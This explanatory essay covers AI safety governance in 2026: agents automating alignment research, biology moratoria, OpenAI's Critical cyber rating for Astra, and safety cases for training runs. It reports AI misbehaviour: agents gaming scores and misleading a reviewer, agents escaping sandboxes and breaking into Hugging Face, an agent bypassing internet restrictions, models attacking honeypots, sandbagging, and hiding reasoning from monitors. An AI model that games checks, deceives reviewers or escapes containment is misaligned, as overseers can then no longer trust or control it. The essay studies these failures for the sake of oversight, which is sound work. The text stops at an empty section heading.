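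Some safety researchers deliberately create dangerous behaviour. For example, they might train a small model to cheat on its reward and then look for ways to stop it. Participants in the RLHF discussion argued about whether this helps. A critic could always object that the fix works only on the small model, because a more capable one might learn how its environment works without doing anything suspicious, and cheat later. Studying a model closer to the one people fear would help answer this objection, but it would also require researchers to build more of the abilities that make that model dangerous.

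### Putting models to work on alignment

If models speed up the development of their successors, people working unaided may not be able to keep those successors safe. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models could also speed up alignment researchers' work. In August the company reported a larger experiment, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in full in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

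The experiment covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to fix a small open model. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents then shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

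The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares before taking a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would therefore score zero. They also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

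The agents made progress on all ten failures, and according to Anthropic they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every failure, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the gains also held up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations of up to five turns.

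For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the people had one attempt and no results to learn from. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

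Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it was. It says Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues draw a fairer conclusion, that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a person, and people can then refine what they find. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

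In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence than the main study because Sonnet 5 was optimising the same Petri score that was used to measure its success.

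The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning, but it warns that later models may not.

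Chen and colleagues list other limits. They did not test whether the improvements survive heavy RL on other tasks, which frontier models undergo. Their half-hour training runs can't reveal failures that emerge only over days of work. Above all, the agents needed benchmarks to aim at, and the most dangerous failures may not have benchmarks yet.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this last limit matters. Automated research could fail because the model sabotages it or because nobody finds a solution, though in the second case people at least know that they have failed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor models notice, so that developers wrongly believe the next model is aligned. They expect such errors in work that is hard to judge, which includes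 much of alignment research.

Chen and colleagues avoided some of this danger by using benchmarks to measure success, but any error in the benchmarks then becomes an error in the research. This is a real concern because safety benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Using several at once helps, since the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one.

Safety research may not need ever more capable models. An automated researcher has to be fairly capable, and models that capable can be dangerous. Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, was one of the models that broke into real companies during testing. But Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker than the model it improved, and both already existed, so a developer could postpone its next model and use its current ones for alignment research. To justify building a stronger model for the sake of safety, the developer would need evidence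 that the improvement in alignment research would outweigh the added danger, and these experiments do not provide that evidence.

### Three interventions in biology

Biologists have faced the same problem for half a century, and on three occasions they or their governments intervened before any known disaster.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. No company yet sold anything made with the technique. The request had no legal force, but by most accounts scientists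 respected it.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when roughly 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The precautions for riskier experiments included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the approach into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

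No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but the moratorium probably had little to do with that, because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists did one of the kinds of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Under the strictest containment, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found little or no infection. The pause had given scientists time to arrange containment, and the research then removed much of the worry.

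Governments intervened later in gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious to learn how it might evolve. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. The pause affected about 20 existing projects, and the NIH later exempted around half of them. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a case-by-case review that very few projects went through.

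In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, just before they did, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to replace the rules. His order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, for which the 2014 pause had been voluntary. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, and the science office missed its deadline.

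Nobody can show that the 2014 pause prevented an outbreak. Laboratory accidents that cause outbreaks are rare, so three years without one are weak evidence that the pause worked, and similar research could continue wherever other funders paid for it. Whether covid-19 came from a laboratory is still disputed, so people also disagree about whether an accident of this general kind has happened since.

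The warning about mirror life came much earlier in a technology's development. Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that prey on bacteria. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

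They recommended that scientists not try to build a mirror cell and that funders not pay for such work unless new evidence shows it to be safe. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs and cannot reproduce. So far the warning has held back little research. There is also no record by which to judge whether it has improved safety, because no mirror cell exists. Biologists can check how the immune system responds to a mirror protein, but they can't copy the NIH's mouse experiment without first building a mirror organism.

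### How far the comparison with AI goes

Commercial stakes make restraint harder for AI developers than it was for the scientists at Asilomar. Berg noted in *Nature* in 2008 that most of those scientists had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, and that this was no longer true of biologists. Genentech, the first big company to exploit recombinant DNA, was founded a year after the conference. Frontier AI developers already have customers and investors, and Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing. They can still pause, as OpenAI did after its September incident, but each knows that a rival may carry on.

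The small number of frontier AI developers is more encouraging. Hundreds of laboratories could soon copy DNA in bacteria, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But no funder has the power over AI companies that funders had over biologists. Biologists relied on the same few funders, and in the United States the NIH could make safety rules a condition of its grants.

A large training run is harder to hide than a flask of bacteria because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But an inspector who finds the chips won't know what the model has learned to do, and the developers themselves went months without noticing some of the break-ins of 2026.

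Prominent AI researchers also disagree about the hazard more openly than the biologists did in 1974. *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) analyses six long interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks. Hinton repeatedly put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio also spoke of extinction, while LeCun dismissed such scenarios and argued that engineers can leave out any drive to dominate. The sample is only three people, and all the interviews predate the incidents of 2026. Still, a moratorium that relies on goodwill can work only if leading practitioners believe in the danger, and LeCun doubts the catastrophe itself. Agreement may be easier to reach on narrower hazards that have already occurred, such as a model breaking out of a test.

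It is also harder to say what AI developers should stop doing. Berg's letter named two kinds of experiment, and the mirror life scientists named one organism. Gain-of-function research proved harder to define, which is partly why the NIH exempted so many of the projects it had paused. Hacking ability is even harder to separate out because it comes from the general programming skill developers are trying to produce, so a ban on training models that can hack would rule out training almost any better model.

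Of the ideas from Asilomar, matching containment to estimated danger carries over best to AI. Before running a cyber test with a model's refusals switched off, a developer could have outsiders try to break the test environment, and could run weaker models or easier tasks in the meantime. This would delay particular experiments by days or weeks and wouldn't require anyone to agree about the risk of extinction.

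## Assessing risk while a model is being trained

To match containment to danger, a developer needs some estimate of the danger while the model is still changing. Older high-risk industries have a routine for this, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest. AI developers now do something similar, but they have to repeat much of it for each checkpoint. The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 became the first model the company judged to have reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability.

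### Hazards, paths and tolerances

Assessors begin by deciding which harms to look for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and the ability behind it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not have been possible with the tools of 2021. It must also strike at once or be impossible to remedy. Three kinds of ability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

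These criteria keep the list short, but they exclude hazards that nobody can measure yet. OpenAI keeps several of those on a separate research list, including long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. In 2025 OpenAI warned that a model with this ability and strong cyber skills might get past sandboxes and monitoring, undermining the company's control of every other risk. A little over a year later, its agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Although OpenAI had named the hazard, it admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not extended its monitoring to every run in which models used tools.

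Developers also need to find hazards that are not on any list. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour that is not limited to known categories. It gives the example of a model that can read very long inputs. Assessors might find that the model did not learn dangerous biology in training, but it could still pick up that knowledge from documents a user gives it.

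Assessors next work out, step by step, how an ability could lead to harm. Nuclear and aviation engineers draw event trees, which run forward from a failure to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal gang has to find a flaw in a company's software (probability 0.2), write a program that exploits it (0.5), and stay undetected long enough to do serious damage (0.3). The gang's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. If a model raises the chance of finding a flaw to 0.8, the gang's chance of success rises to 0.12. Assessors then know that they should test flaw-finding, and roughly how much an improvement matters.

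Real probabilities would have to come from experts. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel which cyber tasks a model would have to complete to raise a gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become a benchmark whose score can be related to real-world risk. It is unclear whether experts can answer this question well, since they have few past cases to check their estimates against.

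Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues call this level the risk tolerance, and think regulators should set it. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If a model with a certain test score would create a 20 per cent chance without safeguards, its safeguards have to prevent at least half of these attacks. For a stronger model that would create a 50 per cent chance, they have to prevent at least four-fifths. Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards therefore determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice a developer can often adjust only the model's ability.

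### Forecasting before the run

Much of this work can be done before the model is finished. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as computing power and data increase, and researchers can estimate them from small models and extrapolate to a large one. Campos and colleagues want developers to use these laws to predict which safeguards a model will need, leaving only the tests and open-ended red-teaming to do during and after the training run. This would ease one of Collingridge's problems, because a company that has already paid for training will be reluctant to wait while someone designs safeguards.

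However, prediction error is easier to forecast than ability. No one can tell from a small improvement in predicting text whether a model will be able to break into a web browser. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, as a basis for shared limits across companies. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A forecast made before pre-training may therefore be out of date by the end of RL.

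OpenAI misjudged how quickly its models would progress. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of them reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

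### Testing checkpoints, and how early the alarm must sound

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. Automated tests produce a score, and the company decides in advance what score it will take as a sign that a model has crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. In both, testers use the model's strongest settings and the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because others may later find better ways to use it.

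The framework calls for these tests before deployment, including the deployment of some agents for staff use only. It calls for testing a checkpoint during development only if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A forecast that underestimates the risk can therefore prevent the test that would have corrected it.

Even regular tests can miss some of a model's ability. Suppose a model's ability doubles every four months and engineers test it every three. Between tests, its ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. Suppose also that better prompting and tools, which the testers have not found, would make it 1.5 times as capable as it appears. In the worst case, the model scores just below the alarm level and training continues. By the next test, its true ability is 1.68 × 1.5, or about 2.5, times the alarm level. The company therefore has to set the alarm level at about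 40% of the danger level.

| Months between tests | Growth between tests | Margin, including the factor of 1.5 | Alarm level as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 6 | 2.83 | 4.2 | 24% |

Time spent running the tests and acting on the results has the same effect as a longer gap between tests. If that takes a month, a company testing every three months needs a margin of 3. Constant testing would still leave the factor of 1.5, because testing more often does not make the testers better at drawing out what the model can do. A wide margin also triggers safeguards for some models that are still far from dangerous.

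The calculation works only on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of task a model can complete. Most thresholds, such as "able to devise a novel cyberattack", have no such scale, so reaching 40 per cent of one has no clear meaning.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of ability it tracks. An ability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind that has no precedent.

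| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |
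| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cyber ability. By August its staff were testing Astra, a model not yet on sale. After a few days of strong results, they concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on Astra without waiting for proof. When a threshold is too vague to set a numerical margin below it, acting once developers cannot rule out that a model has crossed it is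 a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included material about those flaws, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, although the test was about known ones.

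In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical.

This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is less clear that one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems, and the experts' role makes it harder to tell how much Astra would have done alone. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious classification. A company with more to lose from delay could have classified similar results as High and avoided the stricter rules for development.

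CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical on 5 November. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, considered highly severe. They had also used it to develop attacks on 588 unknown flaws in the widely used Linux operating system. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a model that barely meets the threshold gets the same rating as one that far exceeds it.

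### What companies require during development

Most safety frameworks began as rules for releasing models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development as well as deployment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now differ considerably on what must be in place while a model is still being trained or is used only by staff.

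OpenAI has the most explicit rules. A model rated High must be protected against theft during development, and one rated High in cyber ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated Critical must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

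In August 2026, OpenAI added requirements that were not in the framework. Code that models write must run in more strongly isolated environments, and the company now monitors all RL training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment testing and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at release.

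Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards as part of normal development, before a model reaches its "critical capability levels", and runs early-warning tests. Its firmest development rule, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), requires a safety case review before a large-scale internal rollout, as well as before release, once a model reaches certain levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. A review before internal rollout would catch a dangerous model before most employees used it, but not before it had acted in training or testing, where most of the known incidents of 2026 happened.

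The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also introduces "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomes these levels but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic used to have the strictest promise. In its first policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead relies largely on a roadmap of safety goals and on published Risk Reports, some of which go to external reviewers. The company's commitments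 now also depend partly on what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

A flexible policy lets a company respond to dangers it did not foresee, but it gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to. Under OpenAI's rule, outsiders can at least ask whether development stopped.

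### The assessors are part of the risk

This kind of risk assessment is reflexive in the narrower sense only if developers examine their own part in it. All three companies are the main assessors of the models they build. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence. The chief executive or his designee then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In the Astra case, the same company wrote the threshold, designed several of the tests, judged the results, approved the safeguards and stood to earn money from the model.

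OpenAI's choice of the more cautious label for Astra shows that this arrangement does not always produce a convenient answer. But the arrangement still makes errors harder to notice, as in Collingridge's example of the lead expert whose views determined the official limit. In November OpenAI brought in assessors from four outside organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the assessors' access too narrow.

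Tests can also influence the model they measure. When staff know which behaviour matters, they train the model to improve it, and that training may resemble the test. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for these targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, but OpenAI had paid particular attention in training to whether it stayed within its authorised scope. Astra may have learned general restraint or just caution in situations that look like the attack.

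A second test makes the narrower explanation somewhat less likely. OpenAI placed Astra in ordinary office tasks at the point where an automatic reviewer had just refused one of its actions, and Astra never tried to bypass the refusal. Tests that outsiders design and keep secret until training ends would be better evidence, because nobody could have trained the model for them.

Companies also rewrite their thresholds as they learn. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels, stopped covering persuasion in its framework, and moved nuclear risks to its research list. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework in two years, and the latest merges the category for misaligned models with the one for AI research. Collingridge would have wanted some of this revision, since a company that never changed its thresholds would be ignoring its own results.

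A company can also revise a threshold because its next model is about to cross it. To tell the difference, outsiders can check whether the company changed the rule before it saw the results, and whether the old rule would have stopped something the new one allows. Anthropic's rewrite removed a rule that could have halted training, so it needs a stronger justification than a change of categories would.

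OpenAI has written one such revision into its rules in advance. It may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Even with those conditions, the least careful developer would influence how much risk the others accept.

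### Where the measurements fail

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI lists sandbagging, deliberately doing worse on a test than in real conditions, among the abilities it is studying. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who suspect sandbagging can assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. This works for ability but not for behaviour, because nobody knows what the upper estimate of a model's dishonesty would be. Astra's perfect record with the honeypots would be weaker evidence of its behaviour outside tests if Astra had recognised them as tests.

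A model can also mistake reality for a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it believed were simulated. A model may therefore behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, so testers who see bad behaviour also have to consider what the model believed.

One way to find out is to read the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's monitors do this, and Chen and colleagues relied on it to catch cheating by their automated researchers. But InfoCom reported in December 2026 that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company wants the criteria for the first shared capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Its newer monitoring system also uses classifiers that examine a model's internal activity, which may still work when the written reasoning no longer shows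 what the model is doing.

Some tests have become too easy. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so the test cannot measure how much more it can do. METR's best-known measure has the same problem. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete in 50 per cent of attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and at least one model had already reached that level. Above a test's ceiling, even a doubling of ability may not change the score, so the margin calculation stops working when developers most need it.

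The remaining problem is that a model may have abilities nobody thought to test. OpenAI discovered that Astra could find unknown flaws while running a test about known ones. This was lucky, since the testers happened to be watching a closely related skill. OpenAI had no such luck before the Hugging Face attack, when its leaders did not realise how much the agents' communication with one another mattered. Open-ended red-teaming is the usual remedy, but testers cannot know when they have done enough.

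### Publishing early or waiting for rigour

Developers defend their frameworks as a way of learning. OpenAI (2023) called its first version a living document and expected each revision to improve its understanding of catastrophic risk. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic's review of its own policy found that having a deadline sped up work on safeguards, especially classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. Other developers then adopted similar policies. GovAI says that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If the companies had waited until they could write a rigorous framework, they would probably have had none when Astra's results came in.

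The same review by Anthropic also found that it is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a serious weakness in a policy built on thresholds. Critics add that the frameworks leave out things other industries consider basic. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, whereas OpenAI requires only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards say almost nothing about how sure the company has to be. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had stated an explicit risk tolerance. They warn that without one, the risk can grow with each model while the safeguards become less and less adequate.

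OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings its own complexity. This view has some merit. Aviation regulators can count flights and crashes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and an exact figure could give a false impression of knowledge.

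Campos and colleagues acknowledge that full quantification will have to wait. Until then, they propose that developers describe a harmful scenario in words and state the highest probability of it they would accept. The number would be rough, but outsiders could use it to see whether a company was accepting more risk than the year before. Developers could do this now without knowing any more about their models.

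Lack of knowledge is also a poor reason to prepare late. OpenAI adopted its current definition of the Critical cyber threshold in April 2025 and left the matching safeguards to be specified later. It did not draw up its stricter security requirements for research until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, about 15 months later. OpenAI could have done much of that work before Astra was finished, and Campos and colleagues had recommended doing it before the final training run.

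## Safety cases and the decision to stop a training run

A company needs more than test results to decide whether to continue training a model. Someone has to explain why those results, together with the safeguards, make it acceptable to continue, and someone else has to be able to refuse. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write down such an explanation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its own most capable models were not training that day because an agent had bypassed the company's internet restrictions eight days earlier.

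### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". The developer gathers evidence and sets out an argument that connects it to the claim. Usually the argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that someone can check. For an RL run, they might be these:

- The model cannot get out of its test environment. The evidence would be failed attempts to break out, by security staff and by other models.
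- If it does get out, the company will notice. The evidence would be the share of staged break-outs that the monitors caught.
- Once the company notices, it can stop the run before serious damage occurs. The evidence would be timed drills.

The September incident is a good reason to check these claims separately. The monitoring caught the agent, but the automatic stop failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. A reviewer who had asked for a timed drill might have found the fault beforehand.

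*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, where one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and British law soon required it. Operators, who had mostly had to comply with detailed rules, now had to show why their platforms were safe.

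A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades. People who write a safety case to get something approved tend to look for evidence that it is safe.

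*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, not only to deploy. At first this looked fairly easy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reasoned that existing models were too weak to cause some of the worst harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so developers could rely on tests of what a model can do. AISI expected stronger models to need different arguments.

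OpenAI has rated Astra Critical, so for cyber attacks it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage. It has to argue instead that Astra cannot reach a target, or would not attack one. Both claims are harder to support, because the evidence has to cover everything a capable model might try. AISI warned against expecting much confidence from the safety cases that researchers sketched in 2024, and said that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

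Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model during training, whereas an oil platform changes little between safety reviews. Evidence from last week's checkpoint is therefore about a slightly different model, so a safety case for a training run needs an expiry date, or a level of ability at which the developer has to make the case again.

### What OpenAI asks for

The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. The guidelines group the technical evidence under alignment, containment and monitoring.

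The part on alignment covers what the training teaches. Staff and AI agents should review the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and adjust the scoring to penalise models that exploit them. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks the run. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its plans from the monitors that read it.

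The evidence for containment comes from repeated attempts to break the training environment, and the evidence for monitoring comes from how reliably a live system detects misbehaviour and alerts someone who can act. OpenAI says it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also say that several senior managers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should be able to trace everything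 a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so they can remove its influence.

OpenAI also wants dissenters to have a say before a run begins, through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why. This is a sensible answer to the Nimrod problem if managers listen to the dissenters.

Mowshowitz thinks the list would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it, though not enough for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. Counting blocked attempts would give developers more evidence, because they are presumably much more common than successful ones.

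The head of safety's veto may be weaker than it looks. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI's safety teams answer to a vice-president of research and safety, who answers to the chief research officer. To block a run, a safety manager might have to overrule the people who decide on his promotion. Performance reviews could also give managers a reason to describe an incident as minor, as well as a reason to prevent one.

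On 18 November OpenAI extended this kind of review across a model's life. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the oversight of a board committee, so it has not committed the group to reviewing every one.

Some outside organisations now examine the evidence too. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims in Apollo Research's own assessment, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. This resembles a safety case, except that the people testing the claims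 did not train the model. Apollo's agreement provides for published reports, but the account of it mentions no power to stop a run.

### Stopping a run that has started

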